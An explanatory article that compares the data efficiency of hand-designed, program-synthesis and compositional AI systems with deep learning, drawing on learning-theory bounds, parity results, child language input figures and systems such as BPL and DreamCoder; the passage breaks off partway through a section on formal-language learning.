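# Can hand-designed or compositional AI learn from less data than deep learning?

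## What is being compared, and what counts as data?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs improve at a task through examples or experience. The dominant method is deep learning. Engineers build a network of many layers of simple numerical units, set its internal numbers (the weights) at random, and let a training procedure adjust them until the outputs are good. The large language models behind chatbots work this way, and they need enormous amounts of text. In an older tradition, people write more of the system themselves, as rules, programs or explicit models of objects and causes. Some researchers in that tradition argue that such systems can learn from far less data and would be easier to understand and control.

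A *designed system* is one in which people (or AI programmers) explicitly wrote the knowledge, representations or learning procedure. *Data efficiency*, also called sample efficiency, is how little data a system needs to reach a given level of performance. Whether designed systems are more data-efficient depends a good deal on what counts as data.

### One task, solved twice

In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) uses the example of predicting the next number in the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8.

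The smallest possible network has a single weight *w*, which is multiplied by the position *n* to give a prediction. Training starts from an arbitrary value, such as *w* = 0, which makes every prediction 0. The error is the average squared difference between the predictions and the right answers, which is 7.5(*w* − 2)² for these four examples. The slope of that curve, 15(*w* − 2), shows which way to change *w* to reduce the error. Gradient descent takes a small step that way, measures again, and repeats. With a step size of 0.01, *w* moves from 0 to 0.30, then 0.56, then 0.77, and reaches 1.98 after thirty steps. The prediction for the fifth position is then about 9.9.

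Real networks do the same with many more weights. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) trained one with about 600,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits. Its accuracy rose from 10 per cent, the level of guessing, to about 98 per cent after some twenty passes through the training images. The extra weights make a network more flexible, but a more flexible network needs more data. Zador points out that a formula with five free parameters can fit all four numbers in the puzzle and continue with 42. One such formula is 2*n* + (4/3)(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4). The added term is zero at the first four positions and 32 at the fifth, so the four examples alone cannot rule the formula out.

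A designed system can solve the same puzzle in several ways. If the programmer has decided that the answer is a straight line, two examples determine its slope and height. The programmer could also write a list of candidate rules and let the system choose. Or the system could search for a program that explains the examples, an approach called *program synthesis*. Suppose the programmer supplies a *domain-specific language* (DSL), a small programming language whose operations suit one kind of problem. This one contains only the position *n*, the numbers 1 and 2, addition and multiplication. The search tries short expressions first. *n* + 1 gives 2 and then 3, so the second example eliminates it. *n* + 2 fails on the first example. *n* + *n* fits every example and predicts 10.

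Two examples were enough because the programmer had already excluded nearly every other formula from the DSL. The DSL acted as a *prior*, which is anything that makes a learner favour some hypotheses before it sees data. A prior can also come from earlier learning.

On real problems, a learned program can be nearly as accurate as a neural network. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Chaudhuri, 2025) describes a program that labels "sniffing" in videos of laboratory mice. It labels two mice as sniffing if they are close together or if their accelerations differ little. Its accuracy was 0.87, compared with 0.89 for a recurrent network, which processes sequences step by step. Anyone can read the program and dispute its rule. The comparison doesn't show which of the two could have learned from fewer videos.

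### Designed and compositional are different properties

Hand-written systems are at one end of a range, with a programmer specifying the whole procedure and the machine learning nothing. Program synthesis comes next, since people write the language and the machine finds the program. Probabilistic programs include random choices, so a learner can reason backwards from an observation to the choices that probably produced it. Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit programs, rules or search. Chaudhuri gives the example of PROPEL, which adds a neural network's output to a conventional controller's, so the controller supplies the expert knowledge and the network corrects it from data. Plain neural networks are at the other end, though even these contain some design. For example, convolutional networks for images are wired to exploit the fact that an object remains the same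 object when it moves across the picture.

A system is *compositional* if it represents what it knows as separate parts that it can recombine for new cases. Its place on this range does not settle this. *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models* (Sinha, Premsri and Kordjamshidi, 2024) illustrates one common test, in which a system that has learned "red" and "car" separately should handle "red car" without having seen the combination. A hand-typed table of questions and answers would fail this test, but a network that passes is compositional even though nobody wrote its parts. The survey also warns that manually written grammars are brittle on raw, noisy input, and cites studies in which neural models are competitive at expressing compositional structure.

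Some advocates of composition do not want hand design. The Gradient's *Strong AI Requires Autonomous Building of Composable Models* argues for machines that build the parts themselves. So a result showing that recombining parts saves data does not by itself show that the parts should be designed by hand.

### Ways of counting data

*Task data* are the examples or interactions a system receives on the task under test. *Pretraining data* are all the data a model trained on before that task. Many of the most startling ratios compare one person's task data with all the data a machine has ever received. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel observes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, replies that those hours follow roughly two decades of pretraining.

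The essay's best evidence is a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, in which people played a simple platform game. Masking the main visual cues about objects raised the time they needed from under two minutes to over twenty. Much of a person's speed on a new task therefore comes from what the person brings to it. In the driving example, however, Patel counts the teenager's sixteen years of physical experience as training data and still finds a gap of at least three to four orders of magnitude. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes, commenting under the LessWrong essay, grants that the usual comparison is unfair but adds that no known general algorithm could take 18 years of varied experience plus 30 hours at the wheel and drive like a person.

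*Synthetic data*, meaning examples generated by a program, should be counted separately. The K2 Team (2026), in *K2-Horizon*, produced roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens (words or pieces of words) for pretraining its language models, four of which share a 22-trillion-token corpus. A count of synthetic data can also leave out the data used to train the generator. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, trained small models on up to 200 million words of child-and-caregiver dialogue, about as many words as a person encounters while growing up, but GPT-4, which was trained on a vast corpus, wrote the dialogues. Under the rules of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized corpora, generated text is exempt from the 100-million-word budget only if the model that generated it was trained solely on a BabyLM corpus (*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, 2025).

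For systems that act, such as game players and robots, researchers count *interaction steps*, the number of times the system acts and observes the result. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing network, gets 100,000 steps on each Atari game, about two hours of play, and on average outscores the human baseline. It does this partly by planning inside a learned *world model*, a representation of how actions change the environment, and partly by reusing its old experience. Byrnes objects to leaving such practice out of the count. AlphaZero, the board-game program, trained on 40 million games against itself, and Byrnes writes that he would still care about that figure even if all but a hundred of the games had taken place "in its head".

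The knowledge that people build into a system has no agreed unit of measurement. One could count lines of code, operations in a domain-specific language or months of engineering. Hand-designed systems rely on this knowledge most, but language models use it too. Patel estimates that each skill of a current language model draws on at least hundreds of human experts who write sample answers and grading rubrics. Their knowledge enters the model as data instead of code.

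The table sets some of these counts side by side. Its game-playing entries follow the LessWrong essay and the discussion under it.

| System | Looks frugal on | Looks extravagant on |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that picks up a new notation from its prompt | Task data: a single example | Pretraining data: tens of trillions of tokens |
| EfficientZero V2 on an Atari game | Interaction steps: about two hours of play | Synthetic data: planning in its world model, repeated reuse of old play |
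| Dreamer 4, which obtains diamonds in Minecraft | Interaction steps: none in the live game | Pretraining data: 2,500 hours of recorded human play |
| Small language model trained on GPT-4's dialogues | Pretraining data: up to 200 million words | Synthetic data: all of it from a much larger model |
| Game learner with a hand-written model of objects, physics, agents and goals | Interaction steps: nearly as few as a person needs | Knowledge written in by people |

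### A child's words and a model's tokens

Most of the debate compares language learning. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) puts a child's input at 100,000 to a million words a month, with a rough ceiling of 30 to 40 million by age three. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* uses a range of 2 to 7 million words a year, which gives 24 to 84 million by age twelve, and the organisers round this up to 100 million. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites about 350 million words for a college-aged adult.

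*DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports pretraining its larger model on 33 trillion tokens. At the nominal 1.3 tokens per word used in *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), that is about 25 trillion words, which is about 250,000 times the twelve-year-old's 100 million and about 70,000 times the college student's total. Patel gets a ratio close to a million by allowing for models trained on hundreds of trillions of tokens. These ratios are all order-of-magnitude figures, but even the smallest is a large gap.

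Children and language models also differ in how their learning proceeds, which the totals don't show. Frank treats each word as a bucket that fills a little whenever the child hears it, and writes a child's ability at age *t* as θ(*t*) = ξ + κ log(*t*/*a*₀) + log *H*. Here ξ is the child's baseline efficiency, *a*₀ a reference age and *H* a constant for waking hours. If the exponent κ equals 1, every hearing counts the same throughout childhood, and if it is larger, later hearings count for more. In fits to vocabulary records of 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese, κ was between 10.6 and 13.3. It stayed around 1 for small GPT-2 networks that Frank trained on up to 24 million words of child-directed speech. Later hearings may count for more because children's brains mature or because children use the words they know to work out new ones, and the data cannot separate the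 two explanations. The vocabulary records also rely on parents' reports of what their children say.

On present evidence, a network trained on a child's input does not acquire a child's abilities. Feng and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model on pooled transcripts from 20 families, about 2.8 million tokens. It scored 67 per cent on a grammar test and 50 per cent on a test of basic world knowledge; guessing scores 50 on both. The corpus is small, though, equivalent to somewhere between two months and two years of a child's listening.

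Children also learn by seeing, hearing and touching the things people talk about. The LessWrong essay argues that this sensory stream, counted as tokens, plausibly matches or exceeds a frontier model's corpus. Patel puts it much lower, at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, and notes that people born without sight or hearing develop the same general intelligence. This evidence is a good reply to arguments from the volume of sensory data, but a weaker one to the idea that some contact with the world makes words easier to learn, since a blind child still handles objects and gets answers to questions.

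### What evolution supplied

The other standard objection is that a newborn's brain is not a randomly initialized network. Colts walk within hours of birth, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the kind of burrow typical of their own. Zador describes evolution as an outer learning loop that runs over quadrillions of individual lives, with each animal's own learning as the inner loop. On this view, training a network from random weights has to replace both loops, so comparing it with a single childhood leaves out most of the child's data.

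The usual reply is that the genome is too small to hold the result. It has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes. (Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes allows a byte per letter.) Zador calculates that listing the brain's 10¹⁴ connections at 37 bits each would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times the genome's capacity. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay hosted by Wellesley College, adds that nothing in the genome can be specific to English or Japanese, because genes do not vary with the language a person speaks. Evolution also cannot account for the difference between people and models that remains after pretraining. Patel argues that an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, whereas a pretrained model still needs masses of expert examples for each new skill.

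The size argument rules out a stored body of knowledge but not a powerful prior, because a short set of rules can wire a large network. Shuvaev and colleagues tested this by training a small "genome" network of about 2,000 parameters to generate the weights of their digit recogniser. The resulting network scored 94 per cent before it had trained on any images itself. But the compression was 322-fold, far less than 600,000-fold. The inherited wiring did not help on pictures of clothing, and on a harder set of photographs it gave the network a head start but did not make it learn faster. Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, are more optimistic. They combined simulated natural selection with ordinary learning and concluded that evolution tunes networks to learn rapidly.

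Patel guesses that evolution found good settings and goals for learning, and left individuals to acquire the knowledge itself during their lifetimes. If so, whatever gives people their head start fits in well under a gigabyte, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to write such a prior by hand. But even a small prior may be hard to find. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years, and according to the LessWrong essay, AI developers would probably have to repeat at least part of that search, through computation or design work.

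## Why would built-in structure reduce the data a learner needs?

In the 2, 4, 6, 8 puzzle, two examples were enough because the programmer's small language left few formulas to rule out. Learning theory makes this exact by measuring the size of the set of candidate formulas in bits and converting that size into a number of examples.

### From bits to examples

A hypothesis is a rule that gives an answer for every input. Suppose a learner chooses among hypotheses that each fit into *k* bits, so there are at most 2ᵏ of them. The examples are independent random draws from the same source as the cases the learner will meet later. A hypothesis counts as bad if its error rate on that source is ε or more.

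A bad hypothesis gets one random example right with probability at most 1 − ε, so it gets *m* of them right with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than exp(−ε*m*). Even if nearly all of the 2ᵏ hypotheses are bad, the chance that any bad one fits every example is at most 2ᵏ exp(−ε*m*). This chance falls to δ or less once

*m* ≥ (*k* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With that many examples, a *k*-bit hypothesis that fits them all has an error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

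For a program of 100 bits, with ε and δ both at 0.05, *k* ln 2 is 69.3 and ln(1/δ) is 3.0, so the learner needs about 1,450 examples. Each further bit adds about 14 examples, while raising confidence from 95 to 99.9 per cent adds only 78. A domain-specific language reduces the data needed by making the right program shorter. If a program takes 500 bits in a general-purpose language and 100 in the domain-specific one, the requirement drops from about 7,000 examples to 1,450.

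The number of examples the formula gives is always enough, but often far fewer will do. In the puzzle, the wrong candidates failed at once, whereas the formula allows for hypotheses that are wrong only 5 per cent of the time. The formula also assumes that the hypothesis fits every training example. For hypotheses that make some mistakes on those examples, *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard version, in which the error on new cases exceeds the training error by at most √((*k* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*m*). Keeping this bound under 0.05 for a 100-bit program takes about 14,500 examples.

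### Why counting weights misleads

A network with a million weights, at 32 bits each, takes 32 million bits to write down. The formula then gives a requirement of about 444 million examples. Yet networks of roughly that size learn to recognize handwritten digits from the 60,000 training images in MNIST, the standard collection of such images.

The calculation goes wrong by treating every setting of the weights as equally plausible. We can instead give each hypothesis *h* a prior probability *P*(*h*), fixed before the data arrive, and a share δ*P*(*h*) of the permitted risk. The same argument then works with ln(1/*P*(*h*)) in place of *k* ln 2. A hypothesis with a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ needs as many examples as a 100-bit program, however many improbable hypotheses the network could also represent. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") build on this idea. One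 common prior gives higher probability to networks that can be compressed into smaller files.

Lotfi and colleagues used this prior to measure how simple trained networks are. They fixed the starting weights and a random set of directions in advance, then trained the network only along those directions. This produced a short list of numbers, which they rounded coarsely and compressed. Their best digit classifier took up 0.38 kilobytes, or about 3,000 bits. For a network of that size that made no mistakes in training, the formula requires about 42,000 examples, fewer than MNIST contains.

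The table gives the error rates guaranteed with 95 per cent confidence. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes.

| Images | Error from guessing | Guaranteed error, trained from scratch | Guaranteed error after pretraining on other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 11.6% | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 58.2% | 35.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 94.6% | 81.3% |
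| ImageNet | 99.9% | 93.5% | not tested |

The guarantees for the harder datasets are weak, and real networks do much better than the guaranteed level. But the networks' file sizes depend on the data in the way the theory predicts. When the researchers shuffled the labels of CIFAR-10 at random, any network that fitted them took up more space than the training data, and the guarantee disappeared. Their bounds also favour small networks, while large ones tend to generalise better in practice, which the researchers list as an unsolved problem.

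*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) uses a polynomial to explain the preference for simple functions. The learner can use all powers of *x* up to the fifteenth, but higher powers are penalised more heavily. If the data lie on a straight line, the learner returns a straight line, even though it could have fitted almost anything. With such a penalty, it would continue the puzzle with 10 rather than 42. In large networks, nobody specifies the penalty. Wilson argues that simple solutions occupy far more of the space of possible weights than complicated ones, so training is more likely to end in one. He cites an experiment in which researchers drew weights at random until a network fitted the data, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones.

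Designed systems and deep learning systems both have a prior, and the one whose prior gives the true rule more probability needs less data. Having fewer parameters does not by itself mean that a designed system will need less data.

However, the prior may itself have been chosen using data. Wilson cites a much better guarantee for CIFAR-10, an error of at most 16.6 per cent, as surprisingly tight. Lotfi and colleagues obtained it by using some of the training images to choose the prior, and they warn that such a guarantee explains little, because nearly all of the learning may have happened while choosing the prior. The same caution applies to a pretrained model that learns a task from a few examples.

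### The limit case: every program at once

The formula requires someone to choose a set of hypotheses. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that uses all possible programs as its hypotheses. Each program starts with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. The predictor drops programs whose output disagrees with the sequence so far, and the remaining weights determine the probabilities of the next symbol.

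Suppose a program of *K* bits generates the sequence. That program is never eliminated, so the total weight of the programs that match the sequence never falls below 2⁻ᴷ. This weight is at most the product of the probabilities that the predictor assigned to each correct symbol, so the product can't fall below 2⁻ᴷ either. If the symbols are bits and the predictor always guesses the likelier one, each wrong guess means the correct bit had a probability of at most one half, which at least halves the product. This can happen at most *K* times, so if the program is 100 bits long, the predictor makes at most 100 wrong guesses, however long the sequence is.

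*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the corresponding bound on the probabilities. At each step, the predictor falls short of certainty by 1 minus the probability it gave the correct symbol. Over the whole infinite sequence, these shortfalls add up to at most *K* ln 2, or about 69 for a 100-bit program. The result extends to sequences that involve chance, where, according to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, the complexity of the true probability distribution limits the total squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities.

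No computer can carry out this procedure, because it requires knowing what every program outputs. Some programs run forever without producing anything, and no general method can distinguish them from slow ones. The length of the shortest program for a sequence is uncomputable for the same reason. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) adds that this length is computable in the limit, meaning that we can approach the answer by running programs for longer and longer, but can never know that we have reached it. Practical program synthesis has to restrict the language and the running time, and even then the search grows steeply with program length.

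The bound also depends on the programming language, because *K* does. Switching from one general-purpose language to another adds at most the length of a translator between them. This makes no difference over an endless sequence, but a few thousand extra bits matter a great deal when the learner has only ten examples. With so little data, learning depends mostly on choosing a language in which the likely answers have short programs.

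### Reusable parts, and the reply from deep learning

One way to shorten answers is to give the language reusable parts. Suppose a language has 16 symbols, at 4 bits each, and a program contains the same ten-symbol routine five times. Written out in full, that takes 200 bits. Defining the routine once under a new name and calling it five times takes only about 61 bits, which reduces the number of examples in the formula from about 2,830 to about 910. If the routine is already in a library from an earlier task, the five calls take about 20 bits and 340 examples are enough, but the data from the earlier task must then be counted too.

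Chaudhuri describes DreamCoder, a system that builds such a library for itself. Its makers gave it a basic language, with operations such as addition and going through a list, and data simulated from physics equations. While writing programs to fit the data, it collected procedures for adding vectors, taking dot products and computing inverse squares, which it could reuse on later tasks.

Deep networks can benefit from the same kind of structure. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call a function *compositionally sparse* if it splits into a manageable number of smaller functions that each depend on only a few variables. Poggio (2025), in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, gives the example of the product of eight numbers, which can be computed as a tree of seven two-input multiplications. For a compositionally sparse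 function of *d* variables, a deep network whose connections follow the tree needs on the order of *d*/ε² weights to approximate it within ε. A network with a single hidden layer can need on the order of (1/ε)ᵈ. With eight variables and an accuracy of 0.1, that is 800 weights versus 100 million, ignoring constant factors.

Danhofer and colleagues also prove that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse. A computer works in small steps, each of which changes a few bits based on the values of a few others. Any reasonably fast computation can therefore be unrolled into a circuit of very simple parts, each of which a handful of artificial neurons can imitate. On this view, deep learning succeeds because layered networks suit a structure that practically all useful problems share, and nobody has to write the parts by hand.

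This is a good reply to the claim that only designed systems can represent things compositionally. It is weaker as an account of learning, because the theorem covers every efficiently computable function, including encryption functions, which are designed so that nobody can learn them from their inputs and outputs. Danhofer and colleagues acknowledge the problem, citing a 1986 result by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali that no efficient method can learn every small circuit from inputs and outputs alone if one-way functions exist, as modern cryptography assumes. An earlier review, *Why and When Can Deep -- but Not Shallow -- Networks Avoid the Curse* (2016), also says it is unclear why practical problems should belong to the class that favours deep networks.

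Seeing the intermediate steps of a computation makes it much easier to learn. Danhofer and colleagues show that a learner can acquire any efficiently computable function when given training examples for each of the small functions that make it up. They suggest that language models get such examples from ordinary text, in which people often write out their reasoning.

### Parity: a proved gap

The clearest proof that a designed method can beat ordinary gradient descent concerns parity. Each input is a string of *n* random bits. The label is 1 if an odd number of the bits in a hidden subset of positions are 1, and 0 otherwise. The learner has to find the subset.

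A designer who knows that the label is the parity of some subset of the bits can find that subset with algebra. Let *s*₁ be 1 if the first bit belongs to the subset and 0 if it does not, and define *s*₂ and *s*₃ the same way for the second and third bits. Suppose the inputs 110, 011 and 010 have the labels 1, 1 and 0. Then *s*₁ + *s*₂ = 1, *s*₂ + *s*₃ = 1 and *s*₂ = 0, all modulo 2. So *s*₁ and *s*₃ are both 1, and the subset consists of the first and third bits. Gaussian elimination, which combines equations to remove unknowns, quickly solves the same problem for hundreds of bits.

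The learner needs only slightly more than *n* examples. Any wrong subset gives the wrong label on exactly half of all inputs, so it fits *m* random examples with probability 2⁻ᵐ. There are fewer than 2ⁿ wrong subsets, so after *n* + 10 examples, the chance that any of them still fits is below 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. For *n* = 100, this means 110 examples.

Gradient descent has trouble learning parity because it relies on small changes that each reduce the error a little, and with parity almost no small change does. If the hidden subset has 50 members, a guess that contains 49 of them is right 50 per cent of the time, the same as a guess that contains none.

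Theorists make this precise with *statistical queries*. A statistical-query learner can request averages over the data, each with a small error, but never sees an individual example. A gradient computed over a large batch is an average of this kind. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proves that when *n* is large, gradient descent with very slightly noisy gradients, on any network of reasonable size, fails to learn a random parity on *n* input bits in fewer than 2^(*n*/10) steps. For *n* = 1,000, that is about 10³⁰ steps. More data would not help, because the theorem already assumes that the learner gets averages over all possible inputs.

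For *n* = 100 the same expression comes to only about 1,000 steps, so the theorem does not settle small cases. Abbe and Sandon also trained a network with three hidden layers on 1,000 pictures of 13-by-13 grids. Each square was black or white at random, and each picture was labelled by whether its number of black squares was even or odd. The network learned the training pictures but did no better than guessing on new ones, while elimination would need about 180 pictures.

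The gap is smaller, but still large, if the learner knows that the subset has only *k* members. There are 161,700 ways to choose 3 bits out of 100. Identifying one of them takes about 17 bits of information, so fewer than 30 examples are normally enough. A statistical-query learner needs on the order of *n*ᵏ queries, or a million in this case. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) found in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that ordinary networks come close to this limit. They trained many kinds of network on strings of up to 30 bits with subsets of up to four. All of them could solve the task, and the number of steps they needed grew roughly as the limit predicts. Accuracy usually stayed near 50 per cent for a long time and then jumped, although training had been strengthening the right solution throughout.

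More training steps don't always require more data. Barak and colleagues used fresh examples at every step in their main experiments, but they also trained networks repeatedly on small fixed samples. Accuracy on new cases could rise suddenly late in training there too, so part of what elimination saves is computation.

Parity is itself compositional, since one can compute it with a running total that flips at each relevant 1. But the labels a network learns from contain no sign of those steps. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) studied transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on the parity of *T* bits. The theoretical upper bound on the model's error grows in proportion to *T* if it writes out intermediate steps, but exponentially if it has to answer at once.

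### How far the parity result reaches

Elimination needs every label to be correct. If 5 per cent of the labels are wrong, the chance that 100 equations are all correct is only about 0.6 per cent, and a single false equation can change the whole answer. Such noise removes most of the designed method's known advantage. Barak and colleagues report that researchers believe learning noisy sparse parities takes on the order of *n* to a power proportional to *k* steps with any method, and that several cryptographic schemes rely on this belief. Networks can learn despite some wrong labels. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) found that transformers were especially good at learning sparse parities from noisy data because of their strong bias toward simple functions. The same bias made them miss some complicated features when an easier shortcut was available.

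The negative results also do not apply to every form of gradient descent. Abbe and Sandon proved that if any efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from a reasonable number of examples, some network of reasonable size can learn it too when trained on one example at a time. In their construction, parts of the network carry out the algorithm's calculations, and others serve as memory that the gradient updates write to. Such a network can learn parities, but somebody has to build the learning algorithm into its starting weights, so it is a designed system trained by gradient descent. Abbe and Sandon expect networks with ordinary random starting weights to fail.

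Whether such a construction can work depends on how much information about single examples the gradient retains. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* that this depends on gradient precision and batch size. If the computer rounds gradients to the nearest thousandth, specially built networks trained on batches of fewer than about 125 examples can imitate any learner, but with batches of many millions they can do no more than a statistical-query learner.

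Most practical problems are also much easier for gradient descent than parity. Abbe and Sandon point out that the objects in a photograph are related to whether it was taken outdoors, which is related to whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A network with random weights can detect that pixel's colour and improve from there. The parity result proves that knowing the form of the answer can help enormously, but it is poor evidence of how much such knowledge helps with images or language.

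### What a prior costs

No prior helps on every problem. Suppose each input is three bits long and has one of two labels, and a learner has seen the labels of seven of the eight possible inputs. If all labellings are equally likely, the eighth label is equally likely to be either one, whatever the other seven were. David Wolpert's 1996 *no-free-lunch* theorem generalises this example. Averaged over all possible ways of assigning two labels, every learner gets 50 per cent of unseen cases right. A related theorem by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David shows that every learner does badly on some task at which another learner succeeds.

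In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) dispute the common argument that these theorems are a reason to design a special learner for each domain, because nearly all of the labellings in Wolpert's average are pure noise. Fewer than one string of bits in 500,000 can be compressed by even 20 bits, while real data sets compress very well. In one experiment, they rearranged tables of airline delays and advertising clicks into images and gave them to convolutional networks designed for photographs. The networks still generalised, although the tables had no spatial structure. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a single flexible learner with a bias towards simplicity can serve many domains.

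That is a fair answer to the theorem, but parity shows that a function with a short program can still be hard for a network to learn. A parity function on 100 bits checks whether a particular subset of them contains an odd number of ones. Writing down the subset takes only 100 bits, but ordinary networks have great difficulty finding it. A designer can still help by recognising simplicity that gradient descent cannot exploit.

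A mistaken prior increases the amount of data a learner needs. If a designer's language makes the true program 300 bits long instead of 100, the formula gives a requirement of about 4,220 examples instead of 1,450. Lotfi and colleagues show the same effect in networks. They compared a convolutional network, whose design treats neighbouring pixels as related, with a plain network, each with 500,000 parameters. The convolutional network generalised better on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. When they scrambled the pixels, it no longer did, and its guaranteed error was worse than the plain network's.

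The learner does even worse if its language cannot express the true rule. The puzzle's language lacks division, so it has no formula for 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. The true rule has a prior probability of zero, and no number of examples will lead the learner to it. Wilson therefore recommends soft priors, which make unexpected hypotheses improbable but never exclude them. He cites networks that favour rotational symmetry without requiring it. On molecules, which have that symmetry, they did about as well as networks that require it, and they did much better on data where the symmetry held only approximately.

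The formula shows why keeping a general-purpose language as a fallback requires few extra examples. Suppose a designer gives 99.9 per cent of the prior probability to programs in the special language and the remaining 0.1 per cent to programs in the general one. If the special language was the right choice, reserving the 0.1 per cent adds less than one example to the requirement. If it was the wrong choice, the learner needs only about 140 more examples than if it had used the general language from the start, though it then has far more programs to search.

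## What have program-learning systems learned from a handful of examples?

In the 2, 4, 6, 8 puzzle, a programmer wrote a small language and a search found the right program in it. Researchers have used the same approach on handwriting, list processing, artificial languages, the sound patterns of natural languages, and physical measurements. Several of their systems learned a new concept from ten examples or fewer. Neural networks have since matched some of these results, usually with a designer's help.

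### Characters as pen movements

Omniglot is a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) used it to test whether a machine could learn a character from a single drawing. The paper's model, Bayesian program learning (BPL), represents each character as a short program for drawing it.

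To generate a character, BPL first picks the number of strokes and the number of pen movements in each stroke. It takes each movement from a library, with probabilities that depend on the previous movement, and sets its size and curve. Each stroke can begin at the start or end of an earlier stroke, somewhere along it, or in a separate place. This gives a character type, ψ. To produce one drawing of that type, θ, BPL adds small errors to the movements, shifts the strokes slightly and warps the whole figure. It then turns the strokes into an image, *I*. Every step has a probability, so the probability of the whole sequence is *P*(ψ) × *P*(θ | ψ) × *P*(*I* | θ).

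BPL learns a character by inferring which programs probably produced an image of it. A fast routine proposes ways of splitting the image into strokes, and a slower search refines the most promising ones. To judge whether a second image shows the same character, BPL refits these programs to the second image and calculates how probable that image is, given the first.

People designed BPL's scheme of strokes, movements and joins, and its model of how ink reaches the page. BPL learned its library of movements and its probabilities from about 19,000 drawings of 964 characters in 30 alphabets, including recordings of the pen's path. After this pretraining, it learned each new character from one drawing.

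In the main test, the learner sees one drawing of each of 20 characters from an unfamiliar alphabet and has to match a new drawing to one of them. Random guessing gives an error rate of 95 per cent. BPL's error rate was 3.3 per cent and people's was 4.5 per cent, although the people answered quickly and had no reward for accuracy. A convolutional network pretrained on the same background images had an error rate of 13.5 per cent, and a *Siamese* network, which learns to compare pairs of images, had one of 8.0 per cent.

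Lake and colleagues also removed parts of BPL to see which mattered. When they allowed only one stroke per character, its error rate rose to 14.0 per cent, about the same as the convolutional network's. When they removed what BPL had learned about how drawings of the same character vary, the error rate was 11.0 per cent. They then cut the background set to five alphabets, which is closer to the number most people know. BPL's error rate rose only to about 4 per cent, while the convolutional network's rose to about 23 per cent. The test with five alphabets is better evidence than the removals that BPL's built-in structure replaces data.

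BPL can also draw new examples of a character. Judges who tried to tell its drawings from people's were right 52 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. This rose to 59 per cent when they watched the strokes appear in order.

### A library that grows

BPL's designers fixed the kinds of parts a character could have. DreamCoder (2020) instead adds reusable functions to its own language by alternating between a wake phase and two sleep phases.

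During the wake phase, DreamCoder receives a set of tasks, each defined by a few examples, and searches for programs that solve them. A neural network guides the search by predicting which operations each task is likely to need. In the first sleep phase, DreamCoder looks for reusable pieces in the programs found so far and adds them to the language as new functions. In the second, it writes random "fantasy" programs in the enlarged language and trains the network to recognise which program solves which made-up task.

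Besides shortening programs, a library makes them much easier to find. Suppose the starting language has 20 operations and a program that sorts a list is ten operations long. There are 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, sequences of that length. If earlier tasks have added five functions to the library, including one that finds the *n*th largest number in a list, the sorting program might be only three operations long. There are then 25³, or 15,625, sequences to try.

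DreamCoder has been applied to eight domains, and it can often learn a function from a few examples. But it also needs other tasks to build its library, and someone has to choose tasks that are easy enough to solve at the start and related enough to share parts.

### Languages from a few strings

A *formal language* is a set of strings that follow a rule. In one standard example, aⁿbⁿ, each string is a run of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb or aaabbb. This resembles nesting one "if … then" inside another in English. Linguists have long argued over whether anyone could learn such rules from examples of correct strings alone, without inborn knowledge of grammar.

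Yang and Piantadosi (2022), in *One model for the learning of language*, built a learner with no grammar written into it. They gave it general operations, such as joining two strings, taking the first character, testing a condition, flipping a weighted coin and calling a function again. Shorter combinations of these operations have a higher prior probability. For aⁿbⁿ, the learner found a program that writes an a and a b, then flips a coin to decide whether to insert another copy of its own output between them.

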